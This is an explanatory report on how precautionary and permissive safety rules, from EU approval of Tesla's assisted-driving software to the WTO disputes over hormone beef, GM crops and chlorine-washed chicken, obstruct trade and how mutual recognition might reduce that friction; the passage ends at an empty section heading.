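# Precautionary and permissive AI rules as obstacles to trade and mutual recognition

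## How can a safety rule become a barrier to trade?

The European Union has a product-safety law for artificial intelligence, the AI Act, under which the makers of some AI systems must prove that they comply before they may sell. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Differences like this have obstructed trade before, above all in food, and they can do so even when no government intends to keep foreign goods out. A company that sells only in its own country has to design and test its product for just one set of rules. A foreign competitor must meet its own country's rules and then the importing country's, so it pays more even when the importing country applies the same rule to both companies.

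Tesla's driver-assistance software is a recent example. The company has long sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The software takes over many driving tasks, but the driver stays responsible and has to watch the road. Americans have been able to use it since the end of 2020 (heise, *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 (Traficom, 2026), which was the first approval in Europe.

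The gap is partly due to a difference in procedure. According to RDW, an authority in the EU has to approve a type of vehicle or component before it goes on the road, whereas in the United States the manufacturer certifies its own product and the regulator checks it once people are driving it. RDW examined the software for a little over 18 months, which leaves nearly four years that testing cannot explain. Tesla's own priorities and the lack of common EU rules for such a system probably each account for some of that time.

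The Dutch approval also applied only in the Netherlands. RDW used an exception in EU vehicle law, Article 39, which lets one member state admit a technology that the common rules do not yet cover. heise noted that a Tesla driver leaving the Netherlands would probably have had to switch the software off. By October 2026, seven other countries had granted national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Approval for the whole EU needs a vote of the member states, possibly on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). France will vote in favour, Reuters reported in *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

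### Who has to prove what before sale

The American and European procedures differ in who carries the burden of proof. Under the permissive American approach, a seller may put a product on the market unless someone shows that it does harm. Recalls, fines and lawsuits come later, if at all. Popa reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) that a US congressman asked the federal road-safety regulator in September 2026 whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after someone had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep. By then the software had been on American roads for almost six years. European authorities have to answer the congressman's question before the first sale.

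The precautionary principle is the view that a regulator may restrict something before science has established that it is harmful. It has weaker and stronger versions. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator who relies on this still has to point to a plausible threat, so a foreign company can sell its product unless the regulator makes a case against it. The strong version moves the burden to the seller, so the company cannot sell the product until it has shown that the product is safe, even if nobody suspects a problem.

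Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has objected that strong precaution gives no guidance, because forbidding a thing carries risks just as allowing it does. For example, delaying driver-assistance software for more testing leads to deaths if the software prevents crashes, but so does selling it early if it makes drivers inattentive. Defenders of strong precaution answer that some harms cannot be undone, and that the seller can supply proof of safety most cheaply because it knows the product best and holds most of the data.

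In practice, nobody has to prove perfect safety. RDW concludes in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that Tesla's system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems already on sale. Even this comparison is open to dispute. According to The News International, a Reuters investigation found the evidence weaker than Tesla claims. Outsiders have trouble checking because Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file confidential.

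Approval before sale often goes together with precaution, but the two are distinct. Governments also require approval for products with well-understood dangers, such as brakes. A country can also be strict about one product and relaxed about another. The United States lets carmakers certify their own cars but makes drug companies prove that a new medicine is safe and effective.

### What trade law calls these rules

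The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the trade agreements among its member governments and hears their disputes. Two of those agreements deal with safety rules. The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, covers measures on food safety and on animal and plant health. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, covers other rules on industrial and agricultural products. Which agreement applies depends on the rule's purpose. A limit on pesticide residue in apples falls under the SPS Agreement, while a rule on the size of the box they come in falls under the TBT Agreement.

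Only the SPS Agreement contains a general duty to assess risk scientifically. A government must base its measure on a risk assessment and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence. This requirement was central to the WTO's ruling on hormone-treated beef. Article 5.7 allows a weak form of precaution. When the evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

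The TBT Agreement instead bars rules that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as safety, national security or the prevention of deception. Scientific information is one of several factors in judging the risk, along with the technology involved and the product's intended use. This agreement is more likely to govern AI rules because they have little to do with food or pests. Da Fonseca Azevedo found in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024) that governments already notify AI rules to the committee that oversees the agreement, but she considers it an open question whether AI fits the agreement at all. The agreement covers products but not services.

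It also supplies three definitions on which much of the later argument depends:

- A technical regulation is a mandatory rule on a product's characteristics or on the way producers make it.
- A standard is a document from a recognised body that covers the same kind of ground, but compliance is voluntary.
- Conformity assessment is any procedure for finding out whether a product meets the requirements. It includes testing, inspection, certification and approval, and in some cases a declaration by the manufacturer.

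A regulation and its conformity assessment can each obstruct trade independently. A company still pays for testing twice if two countries have identical rules on driver monitoring but each insists on running the tests itself. Even countries that fully trust each other's laboratories may have rules so different that no single product passes both.

### Four ways to reduce the friction

The first remedy is common rules. Both sides adopt the same requirement, often by building on an international standard, so the company can design one product. Article 2.4 of the WTO's TBT Agreement already requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under common rules, the importing side can no longer set its rule alone. If it later wants a stricter one, it has to persuade its partner to adopt it too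 or accept that their rules will differ again. Common rules alone do not end duplicate testing.

Under equivalence, the two countries keep different rules, but the importing country accepts that the foreign rule achieves the same level of protection as its own. The WTO's SPS Agreement requires an importing country to accept a foreign measure as equivalent once the exporting country has objectively demonstrated that it reaches the required level. The WTO's TBT Agreement requires the importing country only to give "positive consideration" to accepting it. Demonstrating equivalence is hard because both governments have to measure protection on the same scale, which is easier for the number of bacteria on a chicken than for the fairness of software that ranks job applicants.

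Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), each side usually accepts the other's test results or certificates but not its rules, so exports must still meet the importing side's requirements. A laboratory in Ohio, for example, could certify that a machine meets European requirements. The importing side gives up control over who does the checking, so it has to trust the foreign laboratories. Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement mentions accreditation, a formal check on a laboratory's competence, as one ground for that trust.

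In *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, Guinea, Sharma and colleagues propose such an arrangement for machinery and electrical equipment. Where EU law requires a third-party check on these goods, an American exporter must currently use a notified body inside the EU, which is an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to do the checks. Guinea and colleagues expect more competition among testers to reduce prices and waiting times. Six industry associations paid for the paper, so its forecasts call for some caution, but its description of the mechanism is uncontroversial.

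One side can also recognize the other's rules without requiring the same in return. The EU does this for personal data through adequacy decisions, in which the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects such data well enough for it to flow there freely. The side granting recognition gives up case-by-case control and the chance to bargain for reciprocal treatment. It can still withdraw the decision, so companies that rely on it cannot be sure how long it will last.

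The Tesla case comes close to this fourth method. Finland did not have to accept the Dutch approval. Traficom used it as a starting point, assessed the software's safety with particular attention to Finnish conditions, and was still working on the assessment in late June. Finland approved the software in November, Euronews reported in *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). This was seven months after the Dutch approval, even though the two countries share a body of vehicle law and a single market. Recognition will probably take longer between governments with less in common.

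### Adaptation cost and proof cost

The remedy that helps depends on which cost keeps a company out of a foreign market. Adaptation cost is what the company spends to make its product meet the foreign rule, and proof cost is what it spends to show that the product meets it. The figures below are for a hypothetical company.

Suppose a company expects a margin of €500,000 from sales in a foreign market, before compliance costs. Adapting the product would cost €300,000 and proving compliance €250,000, for a total of €550,000, so the company does not enter. If the importing country then agrees to accept tests from the company's home laboratory, and the cost of proving compliance falls to €50,000, the total drops to €350,000 and the company enters. But if adaptation cost €480,000, the total would be €530,000 even with the agreement, and the company would still stay out.

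| Situation | Adaptation cost | Proof cost | Result after both costs | Does the company enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition | €300,000 | €250,000 | −€50,000 | No |
| Recognition of home tests | €300,000 | €50,000 | +€150,000 | Yes |
| Expensive adaptation, no recognition | €480,000 | €250,000 | −€230,000 | No |
| Expensive adaptation, recognition of home tests | €480,000 | €50,000 | −€30,000 | No |

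The company enters when its margin exceeds the combined cost of testing and adaptation. With these numbers, recognition of tests changes the decision only if adaptation costs between €250,000 and €450,000. Below that range the company would enter without recognition, and above it the company would stay out even with recognition. Under equivalence, the importing country would accept the product as built for the home market, so adaptation would cost nothing and the company in the last row would enter with €450,000 to spare.

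Tesla has borne both kinds of cost. It has had to adapt its product, and its European cars run different software versions from its American ones. In November 2026 RDW approved a change that lets the European software exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Tesla itself had requested the change while the EU vote was still pending.

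The proof took much more work. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) cites more than 400 separate compliance requirements. RDW reports over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the software in Europe. RDW's account mentions only European driving data, so the far greater distance Americans had driven with the software seems to have saved Tesla little or no work.

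General evidence on the cost of proving compliance is old and comes mostly from physical goods. Guinea and colleagues cite a 1998 US International Trade Commission report that put the cost of duplicate conformity assessment at 5 to 10% of an information technology product's value. They also cite Y. J. Jang, who studied mutual recognition agreements in 22 manufacturing sectors and found that exports rose by 50% on average among companies that already sold abroad, and by 12.5% through new entrants. If that pattern holds elsewhere, recognition mainly helps companies that already export, rather than newcomers like the one in the illustration.

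A software company can prove compliance for one version and then sell any number of copies, so the cost per copy may be tiny. But it also updates the product constantly, and a significant update can require new proof. After a product changes, the TBT Agreement limits reassessment to what is necessary for adequate confidence that it still complies, but that could still be a lot of work for a system that changes every few weeks. Supervision adds more work. RDW requires Tesla to report on its approved software every month, while the usual interval is a year. These costs depend little on how much a company sells. An exporter expecting a margin of €5 million would enter the market in every row of the table, while a small exporter with the same product might not enter in any.

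## What did the WTO decide about hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops?

A company that cannot profitably meet a foreign rule can ask its government to challenge the rule at the WTO. The United States brought two such challenges against European food policy, first over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and then over genetically modified crops. It won an important part of each case, but the EU kept its ban on the beef, and American officials were still complaining about slow approval of the crops four years after the ruling on them.

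### The ban on hormone-treated beef

American regulators have approved growth hormones for cattle since the 1950s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), producers use them on about two-thirds of American cattle and nearly all of those in large commercial feedlots. Treated cattle grow faster on less feed and produce leaner meat.

European opinion turned against hormones in the 1970s, amid reports that French veal producers were illegally using DES, a synthetic hormone that consumers linked to hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. EU governments restricted hormones in 1981 and then agreed to ban their use for growth promotion. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that law on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the governments adopted it again two weeks later. From 1 January 1989 the ban applied in full to imports. It covered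 three natural hormones (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA).

European farmers had to obey the same ban, but far fewer of them had been using hormones. The United States responded to the ban with 100% duties on about $93 million of European goods a year, and kept them until 1996. By then it had a better legal argument, because the SPS Agreement, which requires scientific support for food-safety measures, had entered into force in 1995. The United States and Canada brought complaints under the agreement in 1996.

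### How the Appellate Body reasoned

A three-person WTO panel hears a dispute first, and either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. In August 1997 the panel ruled against the EU, finding that the ban departed from international standards without justification, that it was not based on a risk assessment, and that the EU treated hormones more strictly than comparable animal drugs in a way that discriminated against imports or protected domestic producers. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), upheld only the finding on risk assessment.

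The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards, had adopted standards for five of the six hormones, and the EU wanted more protection than they offered. Article 3.3 of the SPS Agreement allows this. The panel had treated the article as an exception that the EU had to justify, but the Appellate Body called it an "autonomous right" and held that the complaining countries must first present evidence that the measure breaks the agreement. A government may therefore decide to accept no added cancer risk from hormones in meat, even if other governments find that excessive.

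Whatever level of protection a country chooses, Article 5.1 still requires it to base its measure on a risk assessment. The EU argued that a strict measure with a scientific justification did not also need a risk assessment. The Appellate Body conceded that Article 3.3 was "not a model of clarity" but rejected the EU's argument.

The Appellate Body then made that requirement fairly easy to meet. The assessment must evaluate whether harm is possible, but the risk need not reach any minimum size. It can consider how people behave outside the laboratory, including farmers' misuse of hormones. A government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and it may follow a minority of qualified scientists. But it must show a rational relationship between the assessment and the measure, so that the results "sufficiently warrant" the measure.

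The EU failed even this test. The studies of hormone residues in meat had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies showed a cancer risk from the hormones in general, but had not examined residues in meat from treated cattle. The EU also warned that farmers might misuse hormones and that inspectors might not catch them. The Appellate Body accepted this as a legitimate concern, but found that the EU had not assessed it.

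One expert, George Lucier, estimated that out of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as growth promoters. In a footnote, the Appellate Body applied this one-in-a-million rate to the EU's whole population of 371 million and arrived at up to 371 cases, although the estimate concerned only women. The Appellate Body gave Lucier's opinion little weight because he had not based it on his own research into residues in meat.

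The finding on MGA is more relevant to products whose makers guard their data. There was almost no evidence about this hormone, partly because the United States and Canada refused to submit their safety assessments, which they said were proprietary and confidential. The EU objected but still lost on MGA because it had no risk assessment. Under this reasoning, a regulator cannot justify a lasting ban by treating an exporter's refusal to share data as proof of danger.

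### Why precaution did not save the ban

The EU also argued that the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a principle, while Canada called it an emerging principle of law. The Appellate Body declined to settle the question. It noted that the SPS Agreement already reflects precaution in several places, including in the right to choose a high level of protection, and that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments act cautiously when people might die. But it held that the principle could not override the explicit duty to assess risk.

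Article 5.7, on provisional measures, was the obvious defence for a precautionary ban, but the EU had explicitly told the panel that it was not relying on that article. This was probably because the EU would have had to treat the ban as temporary, whereas it maintained that it already had enough evidence.

The accusation of protectionism failed too. The panel had pointed out that the EU allowed unlimited residues of carbadox and olaquindox, two drugs that promote growth in piglets. It also observed that Europe had too much beef at the time but wanted its pork to compete abroad. The Appellate Body agreed that the EU could not justify treating these drugs so differently from the banned hormones. But it found that the ban responded to real public anxiety about cancer and to scandals over black-market veterinary drugs, and that the EU needed a common rule because its member states had different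 ones. The Congressional Research Service adds that many European cattle producers supported the ban partly because they feared cheaper imports. When public fear and commercial interest support the same rule, it is hard to prove that a government acted only to protect its producers.

### Sanctions, new studies and no final answer

The EU could comply with the ruling either by lifting the ban or by supplying the missing assessment. An arbitrator gave it until 13 May 1999. The EU commissioned 17 studies but had not finished its review by then, and it kept the ban in place.

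The United States then asked for permission to retaliate against $202 million of European trade a year. WTO arbitrators allowed it $116.8 million and allowed Canada C$11.3 million. In July 1999 the United States imposed duties of 100% on products such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and Dijon mustard. It exempted British goods because the United Kingdom supported lifting the ban. The amount allowed to the United States was about 31 cents a year for each of the EU's 371 million inhabitants, so few European voters would have noticed, although the duties hurt some cheesemakers badly.

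Meanwhile the EU rebuilt its legal case. Its scientific committee concluded in 1999 that oestradiol-17β was carcinogenic, and confirmed this in 2000 and 2002. In 2003 the EU adopted a new law that banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, now relying on Article 5.7 for those five. The EU told the WTO in November 2003 that it had complied, but the United States and Canada disagreed, as the European Commission's *WT/DS48* records. American officials argued that the 17 studies only filled gaps and did not amount to a risk assessment. They also accused the EU of ignoring population studies that found no added cancer risk from oestradiol. In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed newer evidence and found a convincing link between eating red meat and certain hormone-dependent cancers, but said it was "currently unknown" whether hormone residues contributed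 to that link.

The American duties stayed in force, so in November 2004 the EU brought its own case against them. The panel took more than three years and criticised both sides. In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed most of the panel's findings. One problem was that two of the panel's scientific experts had institutional affiliations that compromised its impartiality. The Appellate Body also overturned the findings that the revised ban broke Articles 5.1 and 5.7, but it could not complete the legal analysis. The sanctions could therefore continue, and the Appellate Body recommended that the two sides start another proceeding to decide whether the EU had complied.

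*Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, the official summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), reports that the Appellate Body made no finding either way on the revised ban. More than ten years after the first ruling, the WTO had therefore still not determined whether the ban in force was legal. The Congressional Research Service goes too far in describing this outcome as a ruling that the ban was not incompatible with WTO law. Both governments claimed success. USTR announced the result under the headline *WTO's Appellate Body Vindicates Continued U.S. Imposition of Sanctions* (2008), while the EU called it one of the Appellate Body's most important rulings so far, according to a WTO news item (2008).

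### The EU pays in market access

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation instead. In January 2009 the United States announced duties on a longer list of European products, including a 300% duty on Roquefort. It postponed these changes during talks, and in May the two sides signed a memorandum. The EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones, and planned to raise it to 45,000 tonnes. In return, the United States dropped the planned increases and removed its remaining duties in May 2011. American exporters shipped about 16,500 tonnes under the quota in 2010, roughly three times what they had sold under the previous quota in 2008.

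The deal did not reduce adaptation cost or proof cost. Ranchers selling to Europe still had to raise cattle without hormones, and could show this by joining a US Department of Agriculture programme. But selling without a tariff increased their margin, which made it worthwhile for more of them to bear both costs. In effect, the American beef industry began to supply two products, one for Europe and one for everyone else.

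The quota was also open to other countries, and exporters in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of it. By 2019 the American share had fallen to about 30%, according to Senator John Hoeven's office (*Hoeven Statement on U.S. Beef Exports to the European Union*, 2019). The United States had already taken steps in December 2016 to bring back its duties. In August 2019 the two sides signed a new agreement that reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years (EEAS, *The European Union and the United States sign an agreement on imports*, 2019).

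The total quota and the EU's safety requirements stayed the same. Other exporters, who had been filling about 31,500 tonnes if the 30% figure is right, would have to share 10,000 tonnes by the end. Much of the burden of the second deal therefore fell on countries outside the dispute. Canada got its own settlement in 2017 through its trade agreement with the EU. EuroMeatNews' *EU and Canada ended hormone-treated meat dispute after 21 years* reported that Canada can export 50,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef duty-free and, in exchange, suspended its complaint for as long as the agreement lasts.

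### Genetically modified crops

EU law allowed companies to sell genetically modified crops once they had approval, but the EU approved no new ones from October 1998 to August 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. They challenged what they called a general moratorium, the handling of individual applications, and bans by individual member states on crops that the EU had already approved. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a briefing from a campaign group, points out that they did not challenge the law requiring approval before sale.

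The panel published its decision, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), in September 2006. *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) describes it as by far the longest panel report in the organisation's history. The panel agreed that there had been a moratorium in practice. It found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined, which breached the SPS Agreement's rules on approval procedures. It did not find that the delays also violated the duty to base measures on a risk assessment. Because the breach was procedural, the EU could correct it by reaching decisions, and the finding did not guarantee that those decisions would be favourable.

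The nine national bans that Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had adopted on varieties of maize, oilseed rape and other crops fared worse. The Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, which sides with farmers who use the technology, notes that the EU had already assessed the crops' risks to health and the environment and found them acceptable. All nine bans breached Article 5.1. Governments could not defend them as provisional measures under Article 5.7 either, because that article applies only when there is too little evidence to assess the risks, and the EU had already done so. The bans failed because the EU's risk assessments contradicted them, whereas the EU had lost the beef case because it lacked a suitable assessment.

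The panel did not decide whether genetically modified crops are safe, whether the EU may require approval before sale, or whether European scientists had judged particular crops correctly. A country could therefore have one of the strictest approval systems in the world and still comply with the ruling, if it processed applications in reasonable time and could support its refusals with a risk assessment.

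The EU did not appeal. It held technical talks with the three complainants and authorised 34 genetically modified organisms between the panel's creation and December 2010, according to a WTO news item (2010). At the meeting covered in that item, the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August. USTR's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still lists it as pending.

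### Did the rulings discipline Europe?

Supporters of the rulings can point to several changes. The EU paid for research that it might not otherwise have commissioned, and made its ban on five hormones provisional. It also granted 34 approvals for genetically modified crops in seven years, after granting none for almost five. But that count starts in August 2003, three years before the ruling, so some of the approvals may owe more to the pressure of the lawsuit, or to changes within the EU, than to the judgment. The decision on national bans is a clearer success for the rules, because it established that a member state cannot simply set aside a favourable EU risk assessment and call its own ban provisional.

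Sceptics point out that after two Appellate Body rulings and more than a decade of sanctions, American producers still could not sell hormone-treated beef in Europe. The EU used the new research to defend the ban and never seems to have come close to lifting it. The Congressional Research Service attributes the deadlock partly to the case being about domestic regulation rather than ordinary customs policy. European consumer groups and farm groups both wanted to keep the ban. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with hormones, but it made shoppers more suspicious of beef in the 1990s, and many European producers feared that allowing hormones would put off more customers.

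The sanctions were also badly suited to changing anyone's mind. They hurt European makers of cheese and mustard, who had no say over the beef rule, and raised prices for American shoppers, but did not directly help American ranchers. They were mainly useful in bargaining, since the United States could offer to remove them in exchange for a quota.

On this evidence, the defenders are right that WTO law improves procedure, since it made the EU produce reasons and reach decisions. The sceptics are right about market access, because WTO law could not make European governments give up a popular rule. The WTO cannot repeal a law, and if a government refuses to comply, the complaining country can at most obtain permission to retaliate, up to a limit that arbitrators set. A government that values its rule more than the trade it loses can keep the rule and accept the sanctions, as the EU did from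 1999 to 2011. The same would be true if a country challenged an AI rule, and the challenge would probably also start with a weaker legal argument, because the TBT Agreement lacks the duty that decided the beef case.

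## Why did food standards stall trade agreements?

Trade negotiations are another way to press for a change that a WTO ruling cannot force, because each side can withhold something the other wants. The United States has tried this with European food rules, especially the rule against washing chicken in chemicals, with little success.

### Chlorine-washed chicken

American slaughterhouses commonly spray poultry carcasses with an antimicrobial solution or add one to the cold water used to chill them. This reduces salmonella and campylobacter, two bacteria that often cause food poisoning. Producers in the EU may use only water unless the EU has approved another substance. This restriction dates from 1997 and covers European poultry as well as imports (Johnson, 2014, *U.S.-EU Poultry Dispute on the Use of Pathogen Reduction Treatments (PRTs)*).

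"Chlorine-washed" is a loose description. In 2002 the United States asked the EU to approve four washes, and only two, chlorine dioxide and acidified sodium chlorite, contain chlorine. The others were trisodium phosphate, which is an alkaline salt, and a mixture of peroxyacids.

Before the ban, the 15 countries then in the EU bought nearly 38,000 tonnes of American chicken and turkey a year, worth between $52 million and $58 million. By 2011 they took about 9,000 tonnes, and US officials believed that almost all of it was bound for other destinations. Bulgaria and Romania bought 54,000 tonnes in the year before they joined the EU in 2007, and none after joining. Johnson cites estimates of $200 million to $300 million in lost sales a year.

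American producers could have left out the chemicals, and Johnson thinks the EU would probably have accepted the meat. Some cattle ranchers adapted this way. But the poultry had sold for only about $1,400 to $1,500 a tonne, which probably left too little margin to pay for a separate process.

### What the scientists found

The European argument for the ban is that hygiene has to start on the farm and continue through transport and slaughter. A chemical rinse at the end could hide earlier failures and would give companies less reason to prevent them.

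A scientific committee examined this argument in the European Commission's *The Evaluation of Antimicrobial Treatments for Poultry Carcasses* (2003). It considered the risk from chemical residues negligible and agreed that the washes reduce bacteria. Chlorine dioxide usually reduced bacteria on carcasses by 90 to 99%. The washes work best on birds that are already fairly clean. If a wash removes 99% of the salmonella, a carcass that started with a million bacteria still has 10,000, while one that started with 50 will often have none. The committee supported washing as an addition to good hygiene, but warned that as a substitute it might "even be counter-productive to food safety".

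The American files contained a different reason for treating the chilling water. Many birds pass through the same tank, and the chemicals are meant to stop bacteria from spreading between them. The committee accepted that this spread was a real problem but pointed to other solutions, such as chilling the birds with cold air or running more fresh water through the tank.

The remaining gap in 2003 was that nobody had identified the compounds the washes might form when they react with meat. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) addressed this in *Treatment of poultry carcasses with chlorine dioxide, acidified sodium chlorite, trisodium phosphate* (2005), which concluded that all four washes, used as described, would be "of no safety concern", and added that they do not replace good hygiene. That left doubt about whether washing might breed bacteria that resist the washes or even antibiotics.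 In March 2008, EFSA found no published data that would settle this.

### The same evidence, opposite decisions

The European Commission had promised the United States at a summit in May 2008 that it would propose lifting the ban. Its *Proposal for a Council Regulation implementing Regulation (EC) No 853/2004* (2008) attached strict conditions. Plants could use only one of the four substances, only on whole carcasses, and had to rinse it off with drinking water. Labels had to state that the meat was "treated with antimicrobial substances" or "decontaminated by chemicals", which would have put off many shoppers.

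The decision lay with the Council, where member states' ministers meet. On 18 December 2008, 26 of the 27 governments voted against the proposal and Britain abstained, according to PoultryMed's *EU ministers reject lifting ban on US poultry* (2008). The European Parliament had already voted 526 to 27 to urge rejection.

The Commission and the Council both accepted that the evidence on resistance was incomplete. The Commission wanted to allow the washes, have companies collect the missing data, and review the approval within two years. It argued that no regulator can realistically aim to eliminate all risk. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 18 December 2008* (2008) invoked the precautionary principle and kept the washes out until the data arrived. It also mentioned risks to waterways and the danger that washes could "mask poor hygiene practices". While the washes were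 banned, European slaughterhouses could not produce data on everyday use, so the evidence would have to come from experiments or from abroad.

The United States went to the WTO in January 2009, and USTR argued that there was no scientific evidence of risk to consumers. The WTO established a panel that November (DS389), but nobody ever appointed its members. USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Poultry Meat and Poultry Meat Products* still lists the case as pending. The American position was strong on residues, where the EU's own scientists agreed with it, and weaker on resistance, where the EU could have defended a provisional measure. The beef case probably also discouraged the United States, because winning it had not opened the market.

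### Why safe meat did not settle it

The United States argued that if the meat carried no harmful residue and fewer bacteria than before, it should not matter how the slaughterhouse achieved this. European governments objected to what cheap washing might do to the rest of the supply chain, and tests on washed meat provide little evidence about conditions on the farm. The Commission had asked EFSA in 2005 about the toxicity of the washes, so a favourable answer did not address this objection.

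In principle, researchers could test the objection by comparing contamination before the wash, or rates of illness under the two systems. Illness rates are hard to compare because countries count food poisoning differently and people also catch salmonella from eggs and other foods. An importing country could also require hygienic farms and still allow the wash. The Commission's proposal went some way towards this, with more frequent inspections at plants that used washes.

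Part of the disagreement was not about evidence. Poultry World's *No US turkey on European Christmas dinner plate* (2008) reported that Germany's agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, spoke of "a different philosophy". Her French colleague Michel Barnier denied that the vote was protectionist and told Americans to get used to hearing that "not only is our system better, but it is different" (The Poultry Site's *EU Rejects Chlorine-Treated Chickens* (2008)). More toxicology could not have changed Barnier's mind. The EU continued to bar washing poultry with peroxyacetic acid after EFSA found no toxicity concern with it either in 2014, though EFSA had a reservation about one ingredient reaching the environment (The Poultry Site's *EFSA Assesses Safety, Efficacy to Reduce Pathogens on Poultry Carcasses* (2014)).

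### What sank the transatlantic trade talks

In July 2013 the EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). Tariffs between them were already low, and economists who modelled the agreement for the European Commission attributed as much as 80% of the possible gains to lower regulatory costs and more open markets for services and public procurement. The agreement's value therefore depended heavily on changes to each side's rules.

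American negotiators raised the issue of the poultry washes, and it was still unresolved in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Commission promised throughout that it would not trade away food-safety law, but many Europeans did not believe it. The *Chlorhühnchen*, or chlorine chicken, became a symbol of the German campaign against the agreement. In surveys for the Bertelsmann Foundation, the share of Germans who thought TTIP was a good thing fell from 55% in 2014 to 17% in 2016.

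Food cannot explain all of that fall, because campaigners attacked investor courts just as fiercely. These tribunals would have let foreign companies claim compensation from a government without going through its national courts. The Commission consulted the public on them in 2014 and received nearly 150,000 replies, most of them hostile. In 2015 it proposed a permanent court with appointed judges instead, which the United States did not accept. Procurement was another obstacle, because European companies wanted to bid for contracts from American states and cities, many of which favour domestic suppliers, and the United States offered little access.

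In August 2016 the German economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said the talks had in effect failed. He said negotiators had not agreed on any of the 27 chapters after 14 rounds. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and his administration did not resume the talks.

Canada's experience suggests that food standards alone need not prevent a trade agreement. Canada had also fought the hormone ban, yet it settled for a quota of hormone-free meat and signed an agreement with the EU in October 2016. That agreement nearly collapsed at the last moment because the Belgian region of Wallonia objected, largely to the investor court.

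Food was a bigger obstacle in 2019, when EU governments approved narrower talks with the United States on industrial tariffs and conformity assessment. The talks no longer covered investor courts or procurement. But the EU also left out farming, which the United States wanted to include, and Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for trade, warned that Congress was unlikely to approve a deal without it. New American tariffs on steel had also strained relations. In 2020 the two sides agreed only on a small package of tariff cuts, including one on lobster.

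Food standards were therefore one of several causes of TTIP's failure, and probably not the decisive one. The talks stopped before chicken could become the last remaining obstacle. But food helped turn the public against the agreement, and it left each side with a demand the other could not accept.

### Britain between two sets of food rules

Leaving the EU allowed Britain to write its own food rules, and American exporters hoped it would relax them. The trade deal the two countries reached in May 2025 gave each side a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes of beef, but imported food still had to meet the importing country's standards, so Britain's ban on hormone-treated beef stayed. The negotiators left chicken out, as Which?'s *Does the US-UK trade deal open the door for chlorinated chicken* explains.

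The EU took the same position when it settled its tariff deal with the United States that summer. The joint statement of August 2025 included a promise to "streamline requirements for sanitary certificates", which could reduce the cost of proving compliance. But the Commission called the food-safety rules themselves a "clear red line", according to Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S.*

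Britain has since moved closer to the EU. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026) describes a published agreement between the two sides on food and agricultural standards, which involves continuing British alignment with EU rules. The Cabinet Office's *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill* (2026) gives 1 March 2028 as the expected start, if Parliament passes the bill and the EU completes its own procedures. Under this "dynamic alignment", Britain will apply the same rules as the EU at the same time, including any later changes. In return, routine border checks and export health certificates, which cost up to £200 per consignment, will end. The government projects that farm exports to the EU will rise by 16%.

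Britain has an economic reason to follow EU food law, because the EU buys 58% of its food and drink exports. But having promised to follow that law, Britain cannot also offer the United States an exemption from it. Sue Davies, head of food policy at Which?, expects the commitment to limit the concessions Britain can make. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, complained in September 2026 that Britain was closing its market to American goods by aligning with EU rules (The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026)). He said this was complicating efforts to expand the 2025 deal (Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026)).

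### How the quarrel reached a technology deal

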